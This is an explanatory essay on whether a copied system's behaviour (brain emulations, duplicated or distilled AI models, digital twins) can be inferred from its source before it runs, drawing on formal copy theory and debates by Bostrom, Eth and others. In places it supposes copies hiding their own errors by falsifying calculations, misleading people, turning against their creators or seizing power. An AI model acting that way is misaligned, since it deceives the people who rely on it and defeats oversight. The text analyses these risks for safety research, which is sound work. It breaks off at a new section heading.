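# Can a copied system's behaviour be inferred from its source before it is built and run?

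## What is being asked, and how a mind or program can be copied

A copied system is a program, machine or organism made to reproduce another one, its source. Examples include a duplicate of a trained AI model and a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write more of it) trained to answer as one particular person would. A computer emulation of a human brain would be another. People who make such copies usually know the source well and hope that what they know will also be true of the copy. How far that hope is justified is a question for neuroscience and machine learning, and partly for philosophy, because it concerns what evidence about one thing can establish about another.

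Suppose that a laboratory has scanned the brain of a structural engineer and used the scan to build a program that should think and act as she did. She practised for thirty years, and colleagues remember her as careful, and as honest even when it hurt her. She once reported a mistake in her calculations that nobody else had noticed, and her firm lost a contract over it. A director at the firm must now decide whether to switch the program on and give it her old work, with access to clients, drawings and the firm's network. He knows a great deal about the engineer, but the program has never run, so he has no observations of its behaviour.

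The general question is which claims about a copy's behaviour an investigator can justify before the copy first runs, given its source and a known process that has produced or will produce it. If the source is a human engineer, the investigator may use her record, meaning what she did and in what circumstances, and her structure, here a scan of her brain. The investigator may also study the copying process, including its known errors and any comparison of the finished file with the scan, and may draw on general theory, including what scientists have learned from other brains, programs and copies. The investigator may not run this copy, even briefly or under guard, or have another machine work out its responses step by step, since that would also be running it. Justifying a claim doesn't require proving it. A high probability is often enough, as it is when hiring a person.

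Having to infer a copy's behaviour before it is built and run is a severe restriction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI developers typically alternate between adjusting a model and testing it until it meets their specifications. Brain emulation would also rely on tests. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define an emulation's faithfulness as a measure of how well its predictions match a biological reference. Those predictions come from running the emulation.

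But testing a copy means running it. A copy with a network connection can do damage in its first hour, and even an isolated one can mislead the people who talk to it. Copying also lets one mistake become many without the usual delay. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while duplicating the finished file costs next to nothing. If the director approves one emulated engineer in the morning, then given enough computers the firm could have a thousand by evening, each with any fault the first one had.

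### Five ways to make a copy

The simplest way to make a copy is to duplicate a file. Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it came along, adds up the products and passes on a result. The file holds these connection strengths, called weights. They are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program repeatedly shows the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers first train the model on a very large, varied collection of data, which they call pre-training, and then on smaller, more specific sets, which they call fine-tuning. What the model has learned is stored as a very long list of numbers, which contains no written instructions such as "be honest".

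Copying such a model means copying its list of numbers. This happens routinely with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, the system that OpenAI has built around several models, with a chat interface, content processing and access to the web. A person who copied only a model's weights would get none of these additions, including any filter that had been catching harmful outputs.

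Emulating a brain is far harder, because there is no file to copy. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the aim as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. With the methods that Zanichelli and colleagues review, researchers record the brain's activity while the animal is alive. After it dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image these with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, people correct the tracing, and modellers turn the resulting map into equations that a computer can step through. With these methods, the engineer's brain could be mapped only after her death, so the director could ask her nothing more.

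Nobody has done this for a human being. The start-up Eon Systems claims to have connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the junctions between neurons), to a simulated body. The company had not released the part that joins brain to body when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). Similar fly models later became an internet craze, and one apparently played a video game. The neuroscientist Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

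Some people give as a reason for pursuing emulation the hope that AI with a brainlike architecture would be easier to align with human values. But a builder can copy a brain without knowing how it produces any of its virtues. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly hypothesise that a database of low-level detail, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, should be enough. The laboratory could therefore have copied every neuron of the engineer correctly and still be unable to identify what made her honest.

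An easier way to copy a person is to use what they have said and written. Imitation learning means training a system to produce what a demonstrator produced in the same situation. Its best-known products are now AI "clones" or "digital twins", which *Who are you?* (2026) describes as agents that impersonate specific individuals. In a typical example, *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) adds marks for timing and rhythm to transcripts of one person's conversations, then fine-tunes GPT-4.1-mini, a general language model from OpenAI, on the result. Other builders leave the model's weights unchanged and put the person's past answers into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it replies. Both methods use only a sample of what the person has said and written, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation"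 because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

Distillation is the same idea with a machine as the demonstrator. Developers collect the outputs of one model, the teacher, and train another, the student, to produce similar outputs, without copying the teacher's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned other models this way, using reasoning written out by its large model R1.

The last method is to repeat the process that produced the source, rather than copy the source itself. A breeder who clones a calm dog gives the new animal the same genes but a new upbringing. An AI developer can similarly retrain a model by running the same training program on the same data, usually from different random starting weights. The new model is made by the same recipe but has different final weights.

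### Similar conduct and similar workings

A copy is behaviourally similar to its source if the two act alike in the situations in which people have observed both, and structurally similar if the internal parts and processes that produce the behaviour are alike. Imitation and distillation are meant to produce behavioural similarity. Emulation is meant to produce structural similarity, in the hope that behavioural similarity will follow. A duplicated file of weights has both, provided that the same program runs it. Cloning and retraining reproduce only causes of the source's structure and behaviour, so similarity of either kind has to arise as the copy develops.

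Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the internal state of the source at time t, I its input and O its output. A rule f carries each state to the next, and a rule g turns a state into something visible from outside:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same series of inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation must therefore produce its outputs through the same internal steps as the source, while a simulation may use quite different ones.

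Applied strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. Brains are noisy and very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny initial difference between two systems grows until their states at any given moment have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a looser standard, under which the copy should stay within the range of what the original might have done if it had met the same noise. So even a perfect emulation of the engineer need only do something she might have done on a given afternoon, not exactly what she would have done.

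Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They explain that a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. Many different brain states could have produced the same diary, and they would lead to different answers to questions the diary doesn't cover.

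The childhood question is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people observed or trained a system and the situations it later meets. (A "distribution" describes how often each kind of situation occurs.) The engineer's copy would meet a large shift on its first day. Her record comes from an office where she had colleagues across the desk, a professional licence to lose and a night's sleep between hard decisions. The program might have none of these, and it might learn that it is a program. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses using an exemplary person such as Gandhi as the template for an AI. It notes that a replica can behave in unintended ways either because it captures some physical detail wrongly or because it gets different inputs. The director has to worry about both, and a better scanner would help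 only with the first.

### An act, a disposition and a rare harm

What the director wants to predict also needs stating, because "how the copy will behave" covers at least three different things.

The director might want to predict a single act, such as whether the program will refuse when a client asks it, on its second day, to sign a safety report for a bridge that no one has inspected. He may have excellent grounds for predicting that it will, because the same client made the same request of the engineer twice and she refused both times. If the copy does refuse, he was right about the act, but he has learned little about the copy's honesty. The engineer may have refused because she disliked the client, or because she had heard that an inspector was watching him.

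Or he might want to know about a general disposition, such as honesty. A disposition is a tendency across many situations, and it can have exceptions. Suppose he is right that the copy will be honest, and a colleague whose father has just died asks it whether his design is any good. An honest person might tell him plainly, soften the verdict, or say that it can wait until next week, so knowing that the copy is honest isn't enough to predict which it will do. People who had known the engineer for decades would probably have disagreed about which she would choose.

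The third target is the absence of some rare and very harmful act, such as falsifying a load calculation to hide the program's own error. A good character is not enough here, because he fears even a single exception. If the engineer had a one in 100,000 chance of doing something disastrous at each serious decision, and made 20,000 such decisions in her career, the probability of a spotless record would be 0.99999 to the power of 20,000, or about 82 per cent. Her colleagues could rightly call her honest and careful, even though she had about an 18 per cent chance of doing something disastrous at least once.

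Success with the third target does not guarantee success with the other two either. A bad scan might yield a program too confused to do anything except repeat itself. The director could confidently predict that it would not falsify calculations, but he could not say whether it was honest, because it would have no settled character. Less extreme failures are also possible. The summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion from 2014, allows for emulations that closely resemble the original person, others that are humanlike without being any particular person, and some that can do certain human tasks but are alien in other ways. The last kind might pass for the engineer in all ordinary work.

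Someone who could predict every act of the copy in every situation would also know its disposition and any rare harm it would cause. A finite list of correct predictions, however long, is not enough to establish either unless something connects the situations on the list to those not on it.

Which target matters most depends on what the director plans to do. For one supervised program whose work others check, a sound judgement of its general honesty might be enough. If the firm runs a thousand copies and each makes a hundred serious decisions a day, a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster per decision means one disaster a day on average. The disasters may not be spread evenly, though, because copies of a single mind are likely to share its weaknesses. A request that causes one copy to fail may cause all the others to fail on the same morning, after months without a failure.

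## Exact, inexact and approximate copies

Logic can partly determine how much a copy must share with its source for the source's good record to apply to it, and for simple programs the answer is exact. In *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts* (2018), the philosophers Angius and Primiero classify copies by comparing their possible behaviours with the source's. An exact copy has all of the source's possible behaviours and no others. An inexact copy has all of them and some others. An approximate copy has only some of them, and may also have others.

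The comparison covers possible behaviours, including those nobody has seen. Even if no client ever offered the structural engineer a bribe, how she would have responded to one is part of her behaviour, and a copy that would respond differently isn't exact.

Angius and Primiero compare programs by their specifications, which describe what a program should do but not how to write it. A Pascal program and a C program can therefore be exact copies of each other. Angius and Primiero also assume that every machine carries out its specification correctly, so their analysis does not cover a duplicate that misbehaves because of a faulty chip. Of the copies in the previous section, a duplicated file of weights is exact if the same program runs it. The others, including distilled models, are most likely approximate. For example, a language model that imitates a woman from her letters will be unable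 to do many things that she could, and it will do some things that she never would.

### A microwave oven with six states

In *Copying Safety and Liveness Properties of Computational Artefacts* (2023), Angius and Primiero describe the control program of a microwave oven as a set of states, each with labels such as "on" or "open", and a list of the permitted steps from one state to another. A run of the oven is a path through these states.

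| State | Power | Door | Also | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | off | closed | | 2, 5 |
| 2 | off | open | | 1, 3 |
| 3 | on | open | error message | 4 |
| 4 | on | closed | error message | 1, 3 |
| 5 | on | closed | | 1, 6 |
| 6 | on | closed | microwaves | 5, 6 |

To heat soup, a user switches the oven on (state 5) and starts cooking (state 6). If the door is open when the user switches it on, the oven shows an error message (state 3), and the user has to close the door and reset the oven before cooking.

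Two such diagrams can be compared with a two-player game. The leader moves through the source's diagram one permitted step at a time, and the follower must answer each move with a step in the copy's diagram that ends in a state with the same labels. If the follower can always answer, the copy TS′ simulates the source TS, written TS ≤ TS′, and this is how Angius and Primiero define an inexact copy. In the game for bisimulation, the leader may choose before every move which of the two diagrams to move in, and the follower answers in the other. If the follower can still always answer, the two are bisimilar, written TS ≡ TS′, and the copy is exact. A copy is approximate if some path through its diagram is also a path through the source's.

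Bisimulation requires slightly more than the same set of runs. Suppose one emulated engineer decides each morning whether she will sign that day's report or refuse, while another keeps both options open until the client asks. Their records could look the same, with some signatures and some refusals, but the two engineers are not bisimilar. The leader can move to a morning on which the undecided engineer still has both options. The follower has to answer with a morning on which the other engineer has already decided, and the leader then picks the option that engineer has ruled out, which the follower cannot match. The difference would matter to a client who hoped to influence the engineer's decision at noon.

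The oven's makers care most that it is never on, open and emitting microwaves at once. Angius and Primiero write this requirement as G(¬(on ∧ open ∧ wave)), where G means "at every point of every run", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The oven meets it, since the table lists microwaves only in state 6, where the door is closed.

An inexact copy can keep this property or lose it. In the paper's example, the copy has one extra step, from state 5 to state 3, so a user can open the door while the oven is on but not cooking. The oven then shows an error, and no microwaves escape. A dangerous copy needs a state that the source doesn't have. One such copy would add a state 7, labelled "on", "open" and "microwaves", and a step to it from state 6 when somebody opens the door. This oven could still do everything the original could, so it would pass any test that only repeated the original's runs.

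### What a copy inherits

The rule about the open door is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A finite run can show a violation, and nothing the oven does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good keeps happening however long the system runs, for example that the oven cooks again and again. No finite run can refute this, because the oven might still cook later.

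For the engineer, "never falsifies a load calculation" is a safety property and "always reports her mistakes in the end" is a liveness property. The director would probably prefer a deadline, such as "reports every mistake within a week". This is also a safety property, because a mistake left unreported for a week violates it.

Both kinds of property are claims about every possible run. An exact copy has no runs that the source lacks, so any such property that holds for the source also holds for the copy. An inexact copy has additional runs, and if even one of them violates a property, that property no longer holds.

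The source's violations are a more reliable guide to how an inexact copy will behave. Angius and Primiero prove that the copy inherits them, because it can repeat every run in which the source went wrong. If a client could have bribed the engineer, the same client could bribe an inexact copy of her in the same way. It follows that if an inexact copy never commits a particular violation, neither does the source. A guarantee therefore passes from copy to source, but the director needs one that passes from source to copy.

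The point about violations does not always hold for approximate copies. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) extends it to them in its introduction, citing the earlier work on the oven. But that work proves the result only for inexact copies, and one of its diagrams contains a counterexample. The approximate oven in the diagram lacks states 3 and 4, and has a light that comes on when the door is open. The original oven breaks the stricter rule "the oven is never on with the door open" in state 3. The approximate oven cannot break it, because it cannot be switched on while the door is open. Similarly, an imperfect emulation of the engineer might happen to lose her one serious weakness, so her failings would be evidence against the copy but would not be conclusive.

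A copy that has some of the source's runs and no new ones inherits every safety property of the source, since it cannot do anything that the source couldn't. It may lose liveness properties, however. Angius and Primiero point out that even the original oven cooks repeatedly only if its users cooperate, because someone could keep opening and closing the door forever. If the step from state 5 to state 6 is deleted, the oven cannot heat food even when users cooperate. The program affected by a bad scan has the same defect, since it would never report a mistake.

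Most approximate copies both lose and gain behaviours, so the source's record holds for the runs that the two share but guarantees nothing about the copy as a whole. Angius and Primiero propose checking only the part of the copy that the source does not account for. Their algorithm pairs states that have the same labels, sets aside the pairs whose next steps fail to match, and searches the states it has set aside for a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property being checked. They use similar checks to design copies. In one example, they remove the oven's error messages and add a grill, on condition that the grill never works while the door is open or the microwaves are on.

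This is close to what the director wants. The algorithm uses only the two diagrams, so the new oven doesn't have to be run.

### Copies of systems that learn

The oven's diagram shows which steps are possible, while a trained system typically gives each possible answer a probability. Ceragioli and Primiero describe such a system as a learning algorithm together with its training data, and they count another system as a copy if it differs in one of the two. This is a loose use of "copy", closer to retraining with a change than to duplicating a file.

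They imagine a bank that trains a credit-scoring model, M1, on its records of past customers. M1 performs well but discriminates by ethnicity and marital status. The bank trains M2 on the same records with different settings. It also retrains M1 on a local branch's records to produce M3. The bank wants to know how far its experience with M1 applies to M2 and M3.

Ceragioli and Primiero define four grades of trustworthy copy. A justifiably trustworthy copy gives every possible output the same probability as the original does. For the other three grades, someone first picks the outputs that matter. An equally trustworthy copy gives those outputs the same probabilities as the original does, but may differ on the rest. A weakly trustworthy copy makes each of the chosen outputs at least as probable as the original does, and has the same set of possible outputs. An almost trustworthy copy also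 makes each chosen output at least as probable, but its set of possible outputs may differ from the original's.

The invented figures below are for one loan applicant. The bank cares most about spotting bad risks, so the outputs that matter are "high" and "very high".

| Chance given to each level of risk (per cent) | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
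| Justifiably trustworthy copy | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Equally trustworthy copy | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Weakly trustworthy copy | 45 | 28 | 20 | 7 |
| Almost trustworthy copy | 75 | 0 | 18 | 7 |

Ceragioli and Primiero allow higher probabilities as a precaution. Their main example is a program that diagnoses hepatitis, where a slight overestimate of severe cases may only lead to further tests. In lending, the same overestimate can lead a lender to refuse the loan. The grades also measure only agreement with the original, so a justifiably trustworthy copy of M1 would discriminate exactly as M1 does. Ceragioli and Primiero acknowledge that particular ethical properties may need special precautions. For instance, a system that is fair with respect to each of two characteristics may still be unfair to people with a particular combination of them.

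Comparing copies can also help locate the cause of a good trait. Suppose a different credit model shows no bias, and a copy trained on the same data with another learning algorithm behaves identically. The bank then has some reason to think that the fairness comes from the data rather than from a protection built into the algorithm. After many such comparisons, it might make a reasonable forecast about the next copy trained on that data. The grade itself cannot serve as a forecast, because the bank can assign it only by comparing outputs, which the copy must run to produce. Each grade also covers only the applicants and questions used in the comparison.

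Companies often copy copies. All four grades carry down such a chain, so if each copy is weakly trustworthy with respect to the one before, the last is weakly trustworthy with respect to the original. But the probabilities can still drift far from the original's, which makes the grades less reassuring than they sound. Suppose that the bank's model has a 40 per cent chance of refusing an applicant, and that refusal is the output that matters. One branch makes a series of copies, each moving half of the remaining chance of approval over to refusal. Another branch makes copies that each move a third. After three copies, the applicant's chance of refusal is 92.5 per cent at the first branch and about 82 per cent at the second, yet every copy is weakly trustworthy. Ceragioli and Primiero use this construction to prove that two chains from identical systems can continue for ever without copies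 of the same generation ever agreeing again.

Angius and Primiero show that an approximate copy of an approximate copy, in the sense of the oven example, need not be an approximate copy of the original. If the first copy keeps one of the source's behaviours and adds a new one, and the second keeps only the new one, then the second shares no behaviour with the source.

### Brains and networks without a diagram

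The oven checks all start from a complete list of what source and copy can do. Given such lists, a computer can test for simulation or bisimulation in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. The lists themselves are the difficulty. Suppose that each of the 125,000 neurons in the fruit fly brain that Eon Systems claims to have emulated could only be on or off. The brain would then have 2 to the power of 125,000 possible states, a number with more than 37,000 digits. (For programs with unlimited memory there is a further obstacle, since no general method can settle such questions for all of them.)

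The states would also need labels. The oven's designers could label state 2 "open" because they had decided what that state was. Nobody can yet label every state of a human brain or a large neural network that amounts to falsifying a calculation. Watching the system for a while cannot replace this labelling because, as Angius and Primiero note, two systems that behave identically over a finite period may still differ.

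A duplicated file avoids part of this problem. A technician can compare two files of weights number by number and, if they match, know that they share every safety property when run by the same program, without knowing what any of those properties are. The director would still have to find out whether the original has the property he cares about, and there is no diagram of the original either.

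## The argument from a well-known human original

Nobody has a diagram of the structural engineer's brain that lists everything she could do, so the director would have to judge her program as people judge one another. He would look at how she lived and expect the program to go on in the same way. Spelled out, his argument has four premises:

1. Investigators know how the source behaves.
2. What they know extends to situations that the source never met.
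3. Copying preserves whatever produces the behaviour.
4. The copy's circumstances will be enough like the source's.

If all four are true, investigators can say how the copy will behave before they run it.

Premises 2 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. If the director knew how the engineer would act in any situation, it wouldn't matter how strange the program's circumstances were. If the program only met situations from her career, he wouldn't need to extrapolate from her record. In practice he needs both premises to hold to some degree. Even if he gives each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴). If a premise is false, her record is not enough to rule out misbehaviour by the program, but this doesn't show that the program will misbehave.

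### Who has argued this way

People who apply this reasoning to brain emulations differ in how much they claim. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume an emulation indistinguishable from the original brain. They infer from the original only that the emulation would start with the person's memories, personality and values, and they expect its own experiences to change it after that. They also expect it to become far more intelligent than any human, and they think it highly probable that a being that cannot die would at some point turn against its creators.

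Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with AI that programmers build from scratch. He argues that a correctly built emulation would be generally safe even without much safety work, since it would have compassion and other human values to the extent that the original person had them. He adds that the brain tolerates small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm, and that psychology and psychiatry could help diagnose antisocial tendencies in an emulation. Such a diagnosis would require examining a running emulation, which the director is not allowed to do, but he could have asked a psychologist to examine the engineer while she was alive.

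In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". She said that emulations would have human values, then added a "maybe" and showed a picture of marching soldiers.

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a society in which emulations, or "ems", do almost all the work. According to Eth, Hanson applies ordinary economics, sociology and psychology to them. He predicts that most ems would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people are today and, on weaker evidence, more law-abiding and trustworthy. These forecasts depend on what is true of people in general and on which people employers would choose to copy, so Hanson doesn't need to know the details of anyone's life. An insurer can likewise estimate how many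 of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The director must decide about one particular program, and an average would help him only a little.

### Bostrom's three possible advantages

In *Superintelligence*, the best-known assessment of the argument, Bostrom (2014) is more doubtful. He considers three reasons for thinking that brain emulation would be safer than AI.

One possible advantage of an emulation is that people would understand its abilities better. Bostrom finds this plausible, because people have long experience of the strengths and weaknesses of human intelligence and none of human-level AI. But this advantage applies only to the mind as it was when copied. People could know what that mind can do without knowing how it will respond when somebody tries to improve it. The advantage is also limited to ability. The director could be sure that the program can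 do load calculations, but he would still have to wonder whether it would falsify one.

Another claim is that an emulation would inherit human motives. Bostrom calls this "far from guaranteed", since capturing a person's values might require a very accurate emulation. Even a perfect emulation would have human motives, and humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. He hopes that the builders would choose people of exceptional virtue, but doubts that anyone could predict how such a person would act in radically alien circumstances, with superhuman intelligence and a chance to take over the world. The argument still supports the weaker claim that an emulation is more likely than an AI to want the sorts of things that humans want, since an AI might value nothing but paperclips.

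The remaining one is a slower takeoff, meaning a slower passage from machines of about human intelligence to much more powerful ones. Bostrom sees no clear reason to expect this. It could happen if emulations used computing power so inefficiently that little was left for sudden growth, or if they gained only in speed and number while AI also gained in quality of thought. A slower takeoff would give people more time to notice a wrong prediction, but it would not make any emulation easier to predict.

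Bostrom thinks that developing emulation first is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI, partly because AI would still come later and bring its own risks. Eth replies that ethical emulations, thinking faster than humans, would be the best possible team to make that later AI safe. He assumes that the emulations would keep the ethics of the people they came from.

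### Predictable, or only more predictable

These writers mostly defend or attack the comparative claim that investigators could predict an emulation better than they could predict an AI designed from scratch. The director needs the absolute claim that investigators could predict the emulation well enough for the purpose at hand. That can easily be false even when the comparative claim is true. If an investigator correctly predicts 80 of the emulated engineer's first 100 answers to hard ethical questions and only 55 of the AI's, the comparative claim is true, but a director who has to be right 999 times in 1,000 still shouldn't switch the program on.

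An objection defeats the comparative claim only if it weakens predictions about the emulation more than predictions about the AI, and many objections do not. Bostrom's doubts about alien circumstances and world domination are a serious problem for the claim that the copy will act as the engineer did. But a newly designed AI would be in equally strange circumstances, and nobody could base predictions on thirty years of its conduct.

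People also know a good deal about human vices, such as when and how humans are selfish, so they would know what to watch for in an emulation. They might have no idea what to watch for in an AI, because artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives, as Bostrom's essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns.

The claim that an emulation would be more predictable than an AI is weaker when the AI's builders have designed it to be understood. Bostrom accepts that an emulation may be more predictable than a generic AI at a similar stage of development, but finds it unclear whether it would stay more predictable under modification than an AI from competent, safety-conscious programmers. Today's leading models are not AIs of that kind, since nobody writes their weights by hand, but they do learn from human writing and so aren't designed from nothing. An emulation could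 therefore be easier to predict than an AI built to maximise paperclips and still be harder to predict than a well-tested language model.

The comparative claim is useful to someone deciding which line of research to fund. But the director isn't choosing between an emulation and an AI, and the claim gives him no reason to trust the program on his own server. Neither claim implies that the copy will be good, since a faithful copy of a habitual swindler might be very predictable.

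### What a record shows and leaves out

The premise that investigators know how the source behaves looks like the easiest of the four, and in the engineer's case a lot of evidence supports it. Her biography includes acts against her own interest, such as reporting the mistake that lost her firm a contract, and a dishonest person would seldom have done that for show. References from junior staff would add how she treated people who had no power over her. Psychological tests use the same questions for everyone, so investigators can compare her scores with other people's. Employers trust pilots and surgeons on similar evidence.

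But a record contains only what somebody noticed. If the engineer once hid an error successfully, her colleagues would describe her exactly as they do now. A good reputation is weaker evidence the more skilled a person is at concealment. Her brain might still hold the memory, and Feygin and colleagues warn that uploading would expose a donor's deepest secrets, at least to the staff who developed the emulation. However, the staff could probably learn those secrets only by questioning the running program, and by then the director would already have made his decision.

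Rare acts are a problem even if nobody has hidden anything. Suppose that none of the engineer's 20,000 serious decisions ended in disaster. If each decision independently carried a 1 in 6,700 chance of disaster, she still had about a 5 per cent chance of a career without one. We therefore can't confidently rule out a rate that high from her record, and at that rate the thousand copies imagined earlier would cause about 15 disasters a day.

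Her record also provides almost no evidence of how she would use great power, because she never had any. She worked under a licence, a manager and building inspectors. Choosing a source who has held high office would help somewhat, but courts and rivals restrain even presidents. Feygin and colleagues remark that the loose formal requirements for becoming US president may work in a large country with some checks and balances, and they advise against using a popular vote to choose the first person to be uploaded. A very capable emulation might face fewer restraints than any politician whose record investigators could study.

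A scan made after the engineer's death would capture her as she was at the end of her life, but her colleagues remember her from mid-career. If illness or grief had changed her since then, even an accurate record of her earlier behaviour would not describe the person who was scanned.

### Choosing whom to copy

Builders who can choose the source can look for someone whose record is unusually good. Feygin and colleagues propose a worldwide search for volunteers aged between 21 and 65. They would exclude the researchers' relatives and people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. They want a compassionate person who values other people's welfare and cares little for status or control. Applicants would first fill in a form and write a short essay, and those who met the basic requirements would sit a deliberately tedious set of tests. The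 remaining few would live with the researchers for as long as the project's resources allowed. This last stage is modelled on the American space programme, which gave new astronauts about 570 hours of classes. Feygin and colleagues argue that the team should know a donor at least as well as astronauts knew their spacecraft.

A procedure like this could do real good. Suppose one applicant in 100 would abuse great power, and the process rejects nine-tenths of these people but only a fifth of the others. Out of 10,000 applicants, 10 dangerous ones and 7,920 others would pass, so the share of dangerous people would fall from one in 100 to about one in 800. But nobody knows what share of dangerous applicants the process would actually reject. To measure it, researchers would have to give great power to both those who passed and those who failed, and see what they did with it.

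The prize makes matters worse. Feygin and colleagues say that the first person uploaded would gain a form of immortality, and they hope that a long stay with the researchers would show applicants as they naturally are. But a person competing for immortality under constant observation has a strong reason to behave well for a few months. The winner is also likely to be someone whose test scores are too high. If half of the variation in scores comes from luck or acting, an applicant who scores 40 points above average is, on a standard statistical model, likely to be only about 20 points above it in reality. Choosing that applicant is still better than choosing at random.

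Selecting a donor for one virtue can also mean losing another. Feygin and colleagues would like a donor who is somewhat passive and averse to conflict. The engineer told her own firm something that lost it a contract, which might have counted against her.

Some critics think that no selection among humans would be good enough. Mineault and colleagues point out that naively copying a human brain would reproduce its weaknesses as well as its strengths, and that high intelligence does not guarantee ethical conduct. They would rather identify particular good features, such as the capacity for cooperation, and copy only those. This might produce a better system, but the argument from a well-known original would no longer apply, because no person with only those features has lived and left a record. One participant in *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, suggested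 learning from elephants, which neither hunt nor make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people every year.

Eth answers the worry about human nature by arguing that the builders wouldn't copy an average human. He thinks most people would rather upload someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially while the technology was new and the public was arguing about who should go first. He concedes that unethical people might have the means to upload themselves, and that in Hanson's competitive world employers would pick ems for profit. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop in which the neuroscientist Randal Koene raised the possibility that a single bad actor could upload himself and become all-powerful.

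Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one of the emulations behaved badly. This safeguard doesn't depend on finding a perfect person. People with different histories are less likely to share a weakness than a thousand copies of one engineer, but if they were all selected by the same tests, those tests might have missed the same weakness in each of them.

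### From the person to the program

Choosing a good source helps only if the copy keeps her good qualities. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's doubt about this, which is that preserving a person's values might require a more accurate emulation than economically useful work does. A company has a reason to stop improving its emulation once clients will pay for it, and that may be before the emulation preserves those values. In Wiley's summary, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also founded organisations that study such risks, imagines highly capable emulations that "aren't quite human", and asks what would happen if losing some humanity brought an advantage.

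Eth's point that the brain tolerates small disturbances is a partial reply. But a brain may still work after a disturbance and yet lose some of its owner's values, and the errors in an early emulation might be large and widespread.

Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve. It falls as AI designs become more brainlike, because they get messier and harder to align with chosen values, and it rises again only when a design is close enough to a real brain to carry human values with it. The curve is a sketch of his reasoning and contains no measurements. If it is right, an unfinished emulation could be more dangerous than an AI that isn't modelled on the brain at all.

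Eth puts neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular person, in the low part of the curve. Bostrom fears that a push for emulation would produce this kind of AI instead, since engineers can imitate parts of a brain without understanding them, and that the result would not have human motives by default. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, attribute similar objections to Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008). By the review's account, an emulated brain may be less moral than the biological one because its surroundings and abilities would be so different, and a brain-inspired AI may be even less safe because it could lack the safeguards that an exact copy would keep.

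Everitt and colleagues also report a reply from Jilk and others, who favour brain-inspired designs. Jilk's group argues that knowledge of human drives would help people to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training, and that proving things about any human-level AI will probably be hard. The second point applies to other AIs too, so it supports the comparative claim, but it does not show that an emulated brain would be as moral as the original.

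Researchers can test the copying premise without waiting for a human emulation, by comparing a model built from a fly's wiring with living flies, or a distilled AI model with its teacher. They can use cloned animals and retrained models to test a related question, which is how much behaviour recurs when the same genome or training procedure is used again. They can test the premise about unfamiliar situations without a copy, by checking whether people or AI models that behave well in one setting also do so in another.

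The useful evidence on the last premise concerns systems whose surroundings or abilities have changed while their origin stayed the same. Such changes are easy to make to an emulation, and Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once somebody starts editing them. Eth expects emulations to avoid modifications that would turn them into agents they didn't want to be. The copy could do this only if it had already kept the engineer's values and could foresee what each change would do to it.

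The director could forbid editing. He could even restart the program every morning from the same saved state, an option Salamon describes, so that it never drifted far from the woman whose brain the laboratory scanned. The program would begin each day with her memories of an office and a body, and would have to learn again that it had neither.

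## What past behaviour settles about new situations

Even if the program restarted every morning, the director would still have to assume that what investigators know about the engineer extends to situations she never faced. Psychologists have long debated how far this is true of living people, and computer scientists have recently proved some limits on it.

### How far people's conduct carries over

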